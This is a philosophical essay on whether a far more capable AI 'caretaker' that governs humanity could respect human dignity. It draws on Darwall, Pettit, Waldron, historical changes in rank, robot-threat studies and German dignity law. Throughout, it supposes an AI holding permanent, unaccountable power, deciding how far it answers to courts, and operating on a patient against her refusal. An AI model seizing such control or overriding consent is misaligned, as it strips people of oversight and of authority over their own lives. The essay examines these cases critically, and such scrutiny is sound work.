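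A superior mind might have a source of moral standing that we lack and can't imagine. Sea turtles can feel pain, but they can't consider and follow ethical norms, and this may be why they deserve less consideration than people. Some future being might have a further property, which Schwitzgebel calls Z, that we can no more conceive of than a turtle can understand cryptocurrency. If moral standing has several sources, we have no clear reason to believe that humans have them all. However, we could never recognise Z, which weakens the idea. According to Clarke and Savulescu, the philosopher Allen Buchanan allows that such beings are possible but thinks no argument could convince us that a particular being was one of them. We would have to take a superior mind's claim to have Z largely on trust.

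Or it might not be clear how many individuals there are. A mind that can split into a hundred copies and merge again doesn't obviously deserve the consideration due to one person, or to a hundred. We might treat it as one for some purposes and give it more weight for others, which Schwitzgebel considers a partly superhuman standing. This case seems the most likely of the three, because even a program with ordinary human abilities would raise the problem if it could copy itself.

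Aquinas thought angels had more of God's image than humans do, but he denied that this deprived humans of the image. His view conflicts with a reader's comment on the post that people who believe God made humans in his image would reject the whole exercise, because "one cannot grade what is given."

### Lower standing or lower priority

If some being did have a higher standing than ours, the obvious disadvantage for us would be that it came first when there wasn't enough for everyone. Suppose 100 people draw lots for 50 places in a lifeboat, so that each has a 50% chance. If a newcomer joins the draw as an equal, the chance falls to 49.5%. If the newcomer is a superior and takes a place first, 49 places remain for the 100 people, and the chance falls to 49%. An equal would therefore have caused about half of that drop. But if 50 superiors arrived and each took a place first, no human would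 get one. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) warns that conscious machines might come to matter more than humans do, and would then have a justified first claim on whatever is scarce, even if humanity suffered for it.

A person can lose priority to a superior being without losing moral standing. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* uses the term "super-patient" for a being whose interests count for more because it has higher moral status, not because the interests are stronger. Suppose a person's headache counts for one and a super-patient's equally painful headache counts for ten. Someone with a single aspirin should give it to the super-patient, but the person's headache still counts for one, as it did when nobody else wanted the aspirin.

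People could even lose their priority to creatures far below them. Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, considers the possibility that insects are sentient and so numerous that their combined interests outweigh ours. That would radically change what we ought to do, but no insect would outrank a human being.

The reason for passing someone over can still matter to their dignity. Etinson (2020), in *What's So Special About Human Dignity?*, compares a robber who shoots a man during a struggle with one who makes him kneel and shoots him from behind. The man dies in both cases, but the second killing much more clearly attacks his dignity. Similarly, a person might lose the last place in the lifeboat because others are too ill to swim, or because a steward thinks her kind matters less. She is equally likely to drown either way, but she has been ranked below the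 others only in the second case.

People might lose their protections as well as their place in the queue, and being sacrificed is more serious than having to wait. Clarke and Savulescu imagine a runaway trolley that will kill a person unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill five sheep. Most of us would divert it. Beings with a higher moral status might similarly conclude that they could sacrifice many of us to save one of them, experiment on us, or eat us. Clarke and Savulescu add in a footnote that such beings might instead regard human moral status as an absolute value, in which case their own superiority would make no difference to how they could treat us.

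Whether a superior being would lower our standing depends on what our protections are. The rule may be that nobody may sacrifice a person for another's benefit, or only that nobody may sacrifice a person for a being of the *same or lower* rank. As long as there is nobody above us, the two rules agree in every case, so people have never needed to decide which of them they believe. If the second rule is the real one, our protections have always depended on our rank, and they would not stop us from being sacrificed for a superior. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with his organs. This suggests that a person's protection doesn't give way merely because there is more value on the other side, which favours the first rule. It isn't conclusive, because the five patients are not a higher kind of being.

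Clarke and Savulescu discuss two philosophers who disagree on this question. Ingmar Persson thinks there could be no moral objection if beings of higher status sacrificed humans to save themselves, since they would only be treating us as morality requires. Nicholas Agar thinks we should avoid creating such beings, because humans would then be the worst off, and justice requires giving priority to the worst off. Persson's conclusion follows only if human protections give way to a higher rank, which is the point in dispute.

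In practice nobody would be certain of a superior mind's moral standing. Clarke and Savulescu argue that if we can rescue either a human or a "post-human", a radically enhanced human with superior cognition, we should rescue the post-human. If the post-human has a higher status, saving the human would be wrong, and if the two are equal, saving the post-human does no wrong. They allow that favouring one's own group may be permissible. But their argument works only because a post-human certainly has at least as high a standing as a person. A machine might not be conscious and might have no moral standing, in which case someone who saved it would have let a human die for nothing.

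Schwitzgebel considers giving AI systems weight in proportion to the chance that they are persons. If the chance were 15%, we would save five humans over six such systems, but a hundred systems over five humans. By the same arithmetic, a single superior mind with a 15% chance of mattering at all would need nearly seven times a human's standing, if it did matter, to be saved instead of one human. Schwitzgebel finds the compromise unsatisfactory because it makes the systems second-class citizens if they are persons.

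## What happened to people's standing when hierarchies changed

Nobody has lived under a superior mind, but hierarchies among people have often changed. Europeans gave up most of their old ranks, and kings sometimes added a new rank above an existing one. These cases show what people lost in practice, though every superior in them was human. Psychologists have tested how people react to machines that rival them. These experiments are closer to care by a superior mind, but they measure people's feelings rather than their standing.

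### From honour to dignity

The sociologist Peter Berger argued in a 1970 essay that modern people had largely replaced honour with dignity. Honour belonged to a person's role, so a knight learned who he was by acting as a knight. *Teaching Honor and Dignity* quotes Berger describing honour as "a demarcation line against inferiors" as well as a source of solidarity among equals. Dignity concerns the humanity that people have apart from all their social roles.

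In *The Politics of Recognition*, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor cites Berger's essay and explains why honour could not spread to everyone. Honour in the old sense, he writes, requires that some people not have it. Montesquieu had said that honour by its nature involves seeking preferences and distinctions. Taylor's modern example is the Order of Canada, a public award that would be worthless if the government gave it to every adult Canadian. By contrast, everyone shares in dignity, and Taylor thinks that only this idea is compatible with a democratic society.

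On this account, the caretaker threatens people's honour much more than their dignity. Surgeons, judges and ministers would lose the esteem that came with their roles, but their dignity never depended on those roles.

People came to believe in equal dignity just as their fixed places in society were disappearing, which is also encouraging, but most of them were commoners, who gained from the change. A French baker in 1800 had fewer people above him than his grandfather had. Under the caretaker, nobody moves up and everyone gets a permanent superior. The history shows that people can live without a hierarchy, but not that they can keep equal dignity when a new one appears.

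Taylor also thinks that dignity depends partly on how others treat us. In some democracies, such as the United States, people thought it essential to call everyone "Mr", "Mrs" or "Miss", rather than calling some people "Lord" and others by their surnames alone. He considers recognition a "vital human need", because we work out who we are in conversation with others, above all with those we love. He reports that some feminists argue that women in patriarchal societies had adopted a low opinion of themselves, and so could not always use new opportunities when the obstacles fell away.

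Something similar could happen to people who had spent their lives being outdone by the caretaker. If it offered to hand back the hospitals and courts, they might believe they were unfit to run them, whether or not they were. They could still get recognition from their friends and families, and Taylor's argument suggests that this would protect them as long as they cared more about those people's opinions than the caretaker's.

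The first generation under the caretaker might find its rule hardest. Taylor says recognition was rarely a problem in the old hierarchies because people's identities rested on social categories that everybody took for granted. Someone born under the caretaker might take its rule for granted too. That would make the arrangement more comfortable but do little to justify it, just as a medieval serf's acceptance of serfdom does little to justify serfdom.

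### Honour for everyone

Elizabeth Anderson, by contrast, argues in a 2008 chapter that Waldron discusses that part of honour did spread to everyone. A man of honour would not trade his independence or self-esteem for anything, least of all money. In Anderson's account, Kant took over this attitude and changed who was entitled to it. The old ethic reserved respect for people of superior rank, whereas Kant's "universalizes respectful standing to all rational agents".

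Anderson's argument could answer Waldron's complaint that being beyond price has little to do with rank. The man of honour both refused to be bought and claimed deference because he saw himself as having what Anderson calls "commanding value". Waldron concedes that he should rethink his criticism of the *Groundwork* if she is right.

Rachel Bayefsky and Antong Liu also doubt that Kant simply replaced honour with dignity. Bayefsky's *Dignity, Honour, and Human Rights* (2013) argues that he appealed to several varieties of both and did not reject honour. *Antong Liu on Kantian Honor* distinguishes a natural desire for honour from honour as a virtue. The two can conflict, and Liu thinks Kant resolved the conflict in his political theory, which tolerates non-moral motives because they can have good effects.

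Anderson and Taylor can both be right, because honour had more than one part. One part was distinction, which depends on how a person compares with others. A superior mind could outdo people in every contest for distinction without reducing the honour they have from refusing to be bought, which doesn't depend on comparison.

How the caretaker came to power might matter more. If people gave up the power to remove their rulers in exchange for better medicine, they treated their independence as something that could be traded. A person of honour in Anderson's sense would at least hesitate to make that trade, however good the medicine was. If the caretaker took power without asking, people would have lost their independence without agreeing to trade it.

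### Prisons levelled up and down

The phrase "leveling up", which Waldron uses for the spread of noble treatment to everyone, comes from Whitman's work on punishment. In *Harsh Justice*, Whitman tried to explain why prisons are so much harsher in the United States than in France and Germany. *Behind bars* (Mark Lewis Taylor, 2003) reports that French and German rules require staff to address prisoners respectfully, as "Monsieur" or "Herr", and that prisoners there get good health care and even paid holidays from their prison jobs. Meanwhile, the American prison population had quadrupled since 1980, and mandatory sentences were longer.

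Whitman traces the difference to rank. European states used to punish people according to their status, customarily beheading condemned nobles and hanging commoners. *Book Review James Q. Whitman, Harsh Justice* says that France and Germany began giving everyone high-status treatment when they extended beheading to all condemned offenders. This removed the special shame of hanging.

Imprisonment changed more slowly. High-status prisoners had long enjoyed comfortable confinement. The American Prospect describes two of Whitman's pictures, a 1718 drawing of Voltaire writing an epic poem in the Bastille and a photograph of Hitler receiving a follower in the garden at Landsberg, where he was held after his failed 1923 putsch. Debtors and political prisoners in nineteenth-century Paris lived riotously at Sainte-Pélagie. Whitman argues convincingly, according to Boston Review's *Harsh Justice*,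 that modern French and German prisons extended this kind of treatment to prisoners in general.

Americans disliked aristocratic privilege, including privileges for high-status prisoners. They made punishment more equal by giving everyone the treatment low-status prisoners received, which the abstract of Whitman's *Harsh Justice* calls "equal opportunity degradation". So a society can treat its members as equals and still treat them badly. Learning that the caretaker regarded all human beings as equals would therefore tell us little about how highly it regarded them.

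Mark Lewis Taylor thinks Whitman should have said more about slavery and racism. Whitman says he will set race aside, but he keeps returning to it, and he calls the historical identification of prisoners with slaves centrally important. Slavery gave Americans a model for treating people at the bottom of society, which included forced labour, flogging and branding. Taylor argues that slavery made ordinary punishment more degrading. His argument is a serious objection to explaining American harshness mainly by the lack of an aristocracy, although it fits Whitman's broader point that old ranks leave behind models of how to treat people.

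Whitman also gives the caretaker's supporters some reason to think a ruler that did not need votes might treat unpopular people better than an elected one does. He thinks European states and their bureaucracies often led the way towards milder punishment, while American politicians won votes by promising to be harsh. He calls this a painful irony, because the harshness grew out of democratic values. But France and Germany are democracies too, and their officials only have more protection from public opinion. Prisoners there can appeal to courts and to voters outside the prison, while the caretaker's subjects have nobody outside to appeal to.

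### Honour under the Nazis

*In the Glass Darkly* (Moran, 2004) reviews an essay on Nazi law in which Whitman makes a more controversial claim. He argues that the emphasis on dignity in postwar European law owes something to the Nazis, and is not only a reaction against them, as most people think. The Nazis extended concepts of honour that had once applied only to high-status people, and they set up courts of social honour, which women, apprentices and other vulnerable workers often used. Whitman saw in this "a real attack on traditional hierarchical norms in the workplace".

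The legal scholar Gerald Neuman replied in the same volume. His *On Fascist Honour and Human Dignity* (2003) distinguishes dignity, which can belong to a privileged group, from *human* dignity, which belongs to every individual. According to Moran, Neuman says it would be shocking if the Nazis had been the first to act on a genuine moral insight that later became part of the law of human dignity. He looks instead to the preamble of the UN Charter and to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and says Nazi honour contributed nothing to the idea of dignity in them. He also finds the evidence about workers mixed because many supposed Nazi innovations had roots in the trade unions of the Weimar Republic or in international labour goals.

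Neuman's distinction seems right, and it answers the claim about human dignity. His point about the international documents is evidence against that claim, though the fact that its conclusion would be shocking is not. Whitman's evidence may still show how a group can raise all its members while shutting others out, and superior minds might shut us out in the same way. Whitman himself says that the promise of being better than someone else was compatible with the worst Nazi crimes. Like the critics of Waldron's single high rank, he wonders whether a society can "maintain everybody at the top of the social scale".

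### A new rank above the knights

In all these cases, people moved up or down within a human order. Cases in which somebody placed a new superior above an existing rank are harder to find, but James I of England did this in 1611. He needed money and soldiers for Ulster, so he created the hereditary rank of baronet, above nearly all knights and below barons. A buyer had to come from a good family and own land worth £1,000 a year. He paid £1,095, the cost of thirty soldiers for three years at eightpence a day each.

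An ordinary knight lost some precedence, because he now had to let baronets go ahead of him. He was still "Sir", and he kept the other two kinds of entitlement that go with a rank: his authority, since he could still sit in Parliament or serve as a magistrate, and his legal protections.

A title that sets people apart can lose more standing from having too many holders than from having another title placed above it, as happened to knighthood under James I. The historian Lawrence Stone, who described the increase in titles as an "inflation of honours", counted more than 900 new knights in James's first four months in England. Elizabeth I had knighted few people, and the title had been valued partly because it was rare. James later did much the same with baronetcies, and their price fell steeply as he looked for more buyers.

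People did care about being overtaken, though. King James promised the first baronets, who had just bought a place above the knights, that neither he nor his heirs would create another rank between them and the barons. The baronets also quarrelled over precedence with the younger sons of viscounts and barons, and in 1612 James decided in favour of the sons.

This case supports the claim that a superior's mere existence takes away precedence and little else. It is a mild case, however, because a rich knight could become a baronet, whereas no amount of money would turn a person into a superior mind. The baronets also had no power to govern the knights, so they resemble the hermit mind more than the caretaker.

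### Princes without principalities

The German princes who lost their territories in 1806 are a better comparison. Under the Holy Roman Empire, many small princes and counts governed their own lands and answered directly to the emperor. In July 1806, with Napoleon's backing, a group of larger German states formed the Confederation of the Rhine and took control of dozens of these territories. Historians call this mediatization because another ruler now stood between the small princes and the highest authority. The empire ended a few weeks later.

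The treaty of 1806 gave the new sovereigns the power to make laws, tax, conscript soldiers, control the police and run the highest courts. Under the treaty, the mediatized princes lost most of their authority but kept their lower courts and their estates, including the forests and mines. A prince accused of a serious crime had the right to be judged by his equals.

Some of the new sovereigns did not respect even this. In 1809 the King of Württemberg abolished the princes' courts in his kingdom. After Napoleon's defeat, the Federal Act of 1815 gave the princes firmer guarantees. Article 14 placed their houses in the high nobility and preserved their equality of birth with the ruling houses. A member of a ruling family could therefore marry into these houses without the marriage counting as unequal. In many ruling houses, the children of an unequal marriage were barred from the succession.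 The Act also exempted the princes from conscription and restored some of their local powers over courts, police, churches and schools.

So the princes lost their sovereignty but remained, in one important respect, the equals of those who had taken it. People governed by the caretaker might similarly say they were still its equals in worth.

However, the princes' equality rested on their belonging to the same small social world as their rulers, with whom they had intermarried for centuries. Their guarantees also came from a settlement among several states, none of which could rewrite it alone. A single caretaker that controlled the courts would be more like the King of Württemberg before 1815, when no congress restrained him.

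The princes' subjects, by contrast, had never had much say in government, so they mostly exchanged one ruler for another. People who already live under a dictator might feel the same about the caretaker, and might even be glad of it. But they, like citizens of a democracy, could lose the prospect of ever governing themselves. Germans did later get rid of princes of both kinds. Because of the revolution of 1848, the mediatized houses lost most of their remaining powers over other people, and the constitution of 1919 abolished legal privileges of birth.

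### Machines that rival people

Since 1997, when the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match, chess players have had to get used to machines that play better than they do. People still crown and admire a human world champion because they treat human chess as a separate contest. The champion can no longer claim to be the best player on earth, but has kept the title, the prize money and the respect of other players.

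People do not always react so calmly to rival machines. In two studies published in 2016, Francesco Ferrari, Maria Paola Paladino and Jolanda Jetten showed participants pictures of mechanical-looking robots, robots with a roughly human shape, and androids that looked just like people. Participants worried most about the harm androids might do to human beings and their identity, and least about the mechanical robots. In the second study, they also judged that androids blurred the line between humans and robots the most, which helped to explain why androids worried them more.

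These studies varied robots' appearance but not their abilities. In another 2016 experiment, which addressed both, Kumar Yogeeswaran and colleagues showed people a video of either an android or a less humanlike robot, and told some of them that such robots could outperform humans at physical and mental tasks. People who were told this found the android more threatening than the other robot. Among those who weren't, the researchers found no significant difference. A machine's likeness to people seems to matter more when it can also outperform them.

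In a 2017 study by Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, some participants watched a video of robots that could disregard human commands, and others watched robots that could not. Those who saw the autonomous robots reported a greater threat to jobs and safety and to human uniqueness, and were more opposed to robotics research. This suggests that people mind machines they cannot command as well as machines that resemble them, although watching a video of a disobedient robot is very different from living under a permanent government.

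Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin (2023) asked participants to rate how essential various traits are to being human. Participants who had first read about advances in AI gave higher ratings to traits that people regard as distinctively human, such as having a personality or a moral sense, than participants who had read about something else. Ratings for traits that people thought they shared with AI, such as the use of logic, did not show the same increase.

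The experiment doesn't show whether people are redefining humanity to exclude machines or learning something from the comparison. The first could be seen as cheating, because philosophers defined human beings by their reason for centuries, and it would be convenient to discover that reason was never essential just as machines became good at it. But people may also be learning what they value, as a man proud of his arithmetic might realise, on buying a calculator, that his friends had never loved him for it. The list of distinctively human traits may already be out of date, because many people have since had long conversations with chatbots that appear to have personalities.

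Rival machines may bring people closer together. Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray reported six studies in 2020, with 3,312 participants. When prompted to think about robots taking over human work, participants showed less prejudice towards other races and religions and were readier to accept members of those groups as leaders or relatives. They also divided wages more equally in an economic simulation. The researchers attribute this to robots making the differences among people look small. If the effect lasted, a superior mind might make people more equal with each other while ending their position at the top. The researchers also warned that automation can worsen relations between groups, for instance when people compete for the remaining jobs.

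None of these experiments measured dignity. A participant who felt threatened by a picture of an android had lost no rights or standing, while someone who has adapted to a subordinate position may feel no threat at all. A well-meaning caretaker should still be careful about feelings of lost status, because they make people unhappy and may change how people treat each other. But the caretaker could relieve those feelings by making people think better of themselves, without giving them the power to remove it.

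## Whether a far more capable mind could respect people

A superior mind could soothe people's hurt pride without respecting them, much as a parent lets a small child win at cards. Whether it could also respect them depends on what respect is. We think that everyone deserves equal respect, and also that some people deserve more respect than others. In his 1977 article *Two Kinds of Respect*, the American philosopher Stephen Darwall argued that these beliefs are compatible because "respect" means something different in each.

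### Esteem and standing

Appraisal respect is the kind Gandhi earned by his magnanimity, and according to Pelser (2023), how much of it people deserve depends on the comparative value of their excellences. Recognition respect gives proper weight to some fact about a person and doesn't depend on merit in this way. A judge who thinks a litigant's argument is hopeless still owes her a full hearing because she is a party to the case. Waldron counts such a hearing among the incidents of legal rank.

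Humphries (2021), in *The Social-Relational View of Recognition Respect*, illustrates the difference with football. Someone who doesn't care about the game can agree that Andy Robertson is an outstanding left-back and do nothing about it. But it is inconsistent to recognise a person as an agent and deny them any right to direct their own life. Agency in Humphries's sense doesn't come in degrees. It requires only that people are aware of themselves as distinct from the world and think they can influence it by their choices. Someone who makes an unwise choice, such as staying at the bar for another round, is still an agent.

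A superior mind might therefore think of the best human mathematics as we think of a child's sums, and still give people full recognition respect. That low opinion would matter only if it stopped the mind from giving proper weight to what people are.

A far more capable mind could respect people as persons or as something else, because recognition respect is always respect for someone *as* something, and not necessarily as an equal. In *A Short History and Theory of Respect*, Mordacci distinguishes hierarchical from egalitarian respect and thinks the hierarchical kind is more fundamental. A footman who makes way for a duke gives proper weight to the duke's rank. Similarly, a mind that gave great weight to human fragility would look after people well, but it would respect them as fragile creatures and perhaps not as persons.

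The mind might also think so little of people that it never blamed them for anything. Philip Pettit, in *A Conversive Theory of Respect*, argues that treating someone as though there were no point in criticising them is disrespectful. We don't hold a toddler responsible for breaking a vase, and a mind that excused everything adults did in the same way would be kind but disrespectful. Pettit thinks people can respect each other as equals only if they are adult and "able-minded". A superior mind might reply that no human is able-minded by its standards, but what matters for Pettit is that people can give each other reasons and respond to them, which they can still do even if something else does it better.

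### Someone who never steps on your foot

In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Darwall argues that respect requires more than giving people proper weight, because their dignity includes the authority to make claims on others and hold them to account. In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, Darwall (2007) gives the example of a man standing on your foot. You could get him to see that you are in pain, perhaps just by grimacing, so that he wants the pain to stop. Or you could demand that he get off. The demand gives him a reason that depends on your authority to make it, and if he ignores it, you have a complaint against him.

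Darwall then imagines a man who takes great care not to step on other people's feet. The man thinks no reason against an action could be stronger than that it would involve stepping on someone's foot, but he denies that he is responsible to anyone for avoiding this, even God. Darwall thinks the man respects a rule about feet but not the people themselves.

The caretaker might be in the same position. Respecting people requires accepting that they can hold you to account. Nobody can hold the caretaker to account, so it seems not to respect them, however carefully it considers their standing in its decisions.

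But "can" might mean that people are *entitled* to hold the caretaker to account, or that they are *able* to. The man who avoids feet denies that anyone is entitled to complain, but the caretaker doesn't have to. It could explain itself when people complained, admit its mistakes, apologise and make amends. Suppose two castaways share an island, and one is so strong that the other could never make him do anything. He can still keep his promises to her and answer her complaints. It would be odd to say he couldn't respect her unless she had the power to force him.

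Humphries thinks the ability to challenge others matters too. Suppose a manager sincerely believes that his colleagues are entitled to challenge him, but nothing in the way the office works would stop him from disregarding them. They can't really hold him to account, so Humphries concludes that respect requires actual powers to contest what others do. The example of the castaways suggests that this is too strong as a claim about one individual's respect for another, but it is more convincing as a claim about institutions. The caretaker is both an individual and an institution.

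The strong castaway can't make his companion any stronger, but the caretaker runs the courts and could give people ways to challenge it. If it believed they were entitled to hold it to account, it would need a very good reason to deny them the means. So a mind that chose to remain unaccountable would probably fail Darwall's test, while one that couldn't help being too powerful to control might pass.

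Darwall accepts that one person can have authority over another. A sergeant may order a private to do ten push-ups, and the private may not give her orders. But she will blame him if he refuses without an excuse, so she assumes that he can see for himself that he ought to obey. Darwall infers that she and the private share a more basic authority, and that anyone who claims authority over people must be able to justify it to them as equals in this respect. But while the sergeant assumes that the private can hold *himself* to account, it doesn't obviously follow that he may hold *her* to account. If it doesn't follow, a caretaker could give people orders and refuse to answer to them without contradicting itself, though it would still fail to respect them in Darwall's sense.

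The caretaker's supporters might say it has authority because it decides better than people do. Joseph Raz held that the normal way to justify authority is to show that people would do better at acting on the reasons they already have if they followed its directions. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), Darwall calls this the wrong kind of reason. Someone who would be richer if he followed his neighbour's investment tips may be foolish to ignore them, but he doesn't owe his neighbour obedience. In *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (2011), McBride thinks Raz's reply to one of Darwall's counterexamples seems to depend on two principles about knowledge. Even if Raz is right, the caretaker would still have to answer for how it used its authority, just as a harbour pilot may have to explain himself to an inquiry even when the captain was wise to follow his directions.

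### Rules, courts and vetoes

People can hold someone to account without being able to remove them. American federal judges, for example, usually keep their posts for life, but higher courts can overturn their decisions. So people who couldn't remove the caretaker might still have some other check on it.

Binding rules would not be enough by themselves. The man who avoids stepping on feet follows a rule perfectly but answers to no one. Somebody would have to apply the rules to the caretaker, and if its own courts did so, it would be judging its own case.

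People might therefore set up a separate human court. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) say in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that human judges are legitimate because the law binds them, people can appeal against their decisions, and they can be held responsible for misconduct. They suggest that courts could seize the money of an AI system that nobody owns, or "arrest" its software, as maritime courts arrest a ship when they can't reach its owner. This might work well against a program that trades shares, but if a mind ran the economy, officers would need its cooperation to seize its assets.

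A human veto would give people more control over what happens next. A council could block a new policy before it hurt anyone. But the council would depend on the caretaker for much of its information, and a veto alone would not get anyone an explanation or compensation for what the caretaker had already done.

Humphries describes two sources of power to contest decisions. Workers who can all walk out have *reciprocal power* over their managers, while workers who can take a dispute to a tribunal rely on *constitutional provision*. He suspects people are safest with both. The caretaker needs nobody's work, so its subjects would have courts and vetoes but couldn't back them up by threatening to strike.

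Pettit's account of respect suggests that the caretaker could answer to the court even if it could cast off these limits whenever it liked. He compares respect with friendship, which isn't real if it lasts only while it is convenient. The test for the caretaker is likewise how it would behave if a ruling went against its wishes. It would be answering to the court if it obeyed even rulings that it thought mistaken, whereas obeying only those it agreed with would amount to taking advice.

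Human governments are in a similar position, since many armies could close their country's highest court by force. But a coup needs thousands of soldiers to cooperate, and some of them may refuse, whereas a single mind needs only to change its own policy. Even after it had answered to people for fifty years, they could still have only its character to rely on for it to continue.

Pettit also says respect can give way to a greater good, such as saving innocent lives. This exception could apply almost every day to a caretaker that runs medicine, leaving very little of the respect it owed. To be answerable, the caretaker would sometimes have to obey a ruling it expected to cause deaths. The caretaker's supporters could reasonably ask whether a well-meaning mind should do that.

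A court also needs standards that its members can apply. Pettit thinks people can reason with each other only because they share standards for what counts as a reason. If someone insists that an elderly aunt is a communist but can't offer any evidence, we begin to doubt that we can reason with him at all. Even if a superior mind were right every time, we couldn't argue with it if all its reasons seemed just as unsupported to us.

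Darwall shows why people's ability to understand the reasons matters more for some purposes than for others. A doctor can ask you to trust her that a medicine will help, because it will work whether or not you understand how. But if she holds you responsible for refusing it, she has to think you could appreciate the reason for taking it if she explained it. The caretaker could therefore know far more about medicine than we do without disrespecting us, but it would need reasons we could follow when it demanded obedience or blamed us.

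People could also judge some of the caretaker's conduct without understanding its science. They could tell whether it had lied to them, broken a promise or operated on the wrong leg. They might never catch it doing so, but an accountant with a perfect record still has to show the auditors her books. Even if the caretaker made no mistakes, respect would require that a finding against it count, including when it said its reasons were too difficult to explain.

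### A patient who refuses treatment

Suppose a sixty-year-old woman refuses a heart operation that the caretaker knows would give her ten more good years. She understands what it has told her, but she dreads another long recovery.

Appraisal respect requires very little here. The caretaker may think her decision is foolish and doesn't have to pretend otherwise. It may also admire how calmly she made it.

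Recognition respect requires the caretaker to give proper weight to the fact that she is a person deciding about her own body. It should listen to her and not treat her refusal as one more symptom to manage. But the definition doesn't specify how much weight is proper. The caretaker could claim that it gave her refusal great weight, but that ten years of life weighed more.

On Darwall's later view, this misunderstands what kind of thing her refusal is. She has authority over what happens to her body, and the caretaker owes it to her in particular not to operate without her agreement. *Bipolar Obligation* describes duties of this kind, in which the person owed the duty can choose whether to make demands and can personally hold the other party to account. She can release the caretaker from its duty by changing her mind, and the caretaker can't do this on her behalf. If it operated while she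 was asleep, she could demand an explanation and compensation. She might be so glad of the extra years that she forgave it, but it would still have wronged her.

The caretaker could still try to persuade her by mentioning her granddaughter's wedding in the spring, which is a good reason to want to live longer. But Pettit thinks respect means offering people reasons and not just using whatever works. If the caretaker waited to mention the wedding until she was exhausted and frightened, because it had calculated that she would then give in, it would disrespect her even though everything it said was true.

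Humphries suggests authorities may put a fence along a clifftop path, but probably shouldn't fine people just for climbing over the fence. In the same way, the caretaker might ask the woman to confirm her refusal a week later, but shouldn't punish her by withholding other care.

If she complained that the caretaker had operated anyway, a court of ordinary people could decide whether she had refused and whether the caretaker had told her the truth. The court couldn't decide whether the surgery was medically right, but her complaint doesn't depend on that, so the gap in ability wouldn't prevent people from judging it.

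### If people no longer enact the status

Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind also connect dignity with recognition respect, but they disagree with Darwall about where dignity comes from. They argue that a community makes something a person by treating it as having rights and responsibilities and by sanctioning anyone who violates those rights, so personhood is not a fact about someone's nature. Dignity is the especially weighty recognition respect due to something because the community has given it this status. They are mainly interested in what status people should give AI systems, but on their account human beings hold their status in the same way.

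According to the paper, when groups want different norms, the one that prevails may change with the balance of power and population. Minds that could copy themselves might therefore quickly gain influence over who counts as a person, perhaps without outnumbering people. The paper cites an experiment in which, in some cases, a minority above a critical size got the whole group to adopt its convention. This effect could also help people, because a stubborn human minority might keep a norm alive among superior minds.

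Leibo and colleagues trace legal personhood to explicit norms, such as statutes, and moral personhood to implicit ones, which people learn by watching how others behave. A caretaker that controlled the law could quickly change people's legal status, but their habits of treating each other as persons would probably last much longer. People could keep their dignity in each other's eyes after losing it in law, which would be worth having even though it would not protect them from the caretaker.

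It is harder to explain, on this account, why taking the status away would be wrong. Leibo and colleagues call dignity a "debate stopper" because an appeal to it is meant to rule out treating someone as a mere tool. But the appeal works only if the other side accepts it. If superior minds stopped accepting it, someone who told them "You can't do this to me" would, on this account, be campaigning for a norm and could not be correcting a mistake about what she was.

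Leibo and colleagues could reply that excluded people have won recognition in the past by campaigning for it. But most of us think enslaved people had a valid complaint before the societies around them recognised it. Darwall can explain this more easily than they can. On his view, people have the authority to make claims because they can make them and answer for themselves, and no community has to grant them that authority. Kant similarly thought people could claim equality with every other rational being. If Darwall is right, a superior mind that stopped treating people as persons would be getting something wrong, even if every other mind agreed with it.

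People might also stop acting on their status even if no one takes it away. Leibo and colleagues imagine someone who lets an AI assistant run his diary, then draft his emails, then suggest his goals and manage his professional relationships, until he merely approves its plans. On Darwall's view, he would still be entitled to demand an explanation from the assistant, as long as he remained capable of making demands and answering for himself. But after many years of this, he might not know enough about his own affairs to ask for one.

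## Treating people as objects, and whether their consent matters

The man who lets an AI assistant run his life agrees to every step. In much of the law, such consent decides whether anyone has done wrong. A surgeon, for example, commits an assault by operating without the patient's permission. But some European courts have held that the way a person is treated can violate their dignity even if they agreed to it. If those courts are right, the caretaker's rule might violate people's dignity even if they voted for the caretaker.

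### The object formula

Germany's Basic Law protects human dignity but doesn't define it. In the 1950s the constitutional lawyer Günter Dürig proposed to explain dignity by describing its violations. According to *Objektformel* (Bratiloveanu 2014), he thought a violation reduces a particular human being to an object, a mere means or a dispensable quantity. He had in mind states that register, brainwash, replace and expel people as if they were things. He took the idea from Kant's rule against using people merely as means. In his view, human beings differ from impersonal nature because they are aware of themselves and can shape their own lives, and treating them as objects denies this.

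The Federal Constitutional Court adopted the formula. In 1969, in a case about a compulsory household survey, it held that the state would treat people as objects if it made them record every aspect of their personalities. But in December 1970 it warned that the formula has limits.

West Germany had amended its constitution to let the authorities open mail and tap telephones without telling the people affected, in order to protect the state or the democratic order. Bodies appointed by parliament, rather than the courts, would review the surveillance. The state of Hesse challenged the amendment, and the Federal Constitutional Court's wiretapping judgment (1970) lists an expert opinion by Dürig himself as part of Hesse's case. The court upheld the amendment, saying that people are often mere objects of social developments and of the law, which they have to obey whether or not it suits them.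 For example, a taxpayer who would rather keep her money is an object of the law in this sense, but people don't generally think that taxing her violates her dignity.

The court therefore added further tests, which *Zum Menschenwuerdesatz des Grundgesetzes* (2017) quotes. To violate dignity, the treatment must call a person's quality as a subject into question in principle, or show arbitrary disregard for dignity in the particular case. It must also express contempt for the value that people have as persons. The court found no such contempt in secret tapping, or in replacing court review with another kind of review. It did strike down part of the accompanying statute. According to the European Court of Human Rights' account in *Klaas ua gegen Deutschland* (1978), the authorities had to tell people about the surveillance once doing so would no longer endanger its purpose.

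The University of Bonn's teaching text *Grundrechte AP4* explains why some such limit is hard to avoid. Most German lawyers think any interference with dignity is a violation, because no other interest can justify it. The court therefore has to exclude acceptable burdens earlier, when it decides what counts as an interference. At this stage, it probably does some of the weighing that it refuses to do openly.

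The caretaker would do rather well under the contempt test, because it has no contempt for anybody and could offer people a complaints procedure in place of independent courts. But the three judges who dissented in 1970 thought that the state may not treat people impersonally, like things, even with good intentions. *Zum Menschenwuerdesatz des Grundgesetzes* also rejects the majority's reasoning, because people should always be subjects of the law and never its objects.

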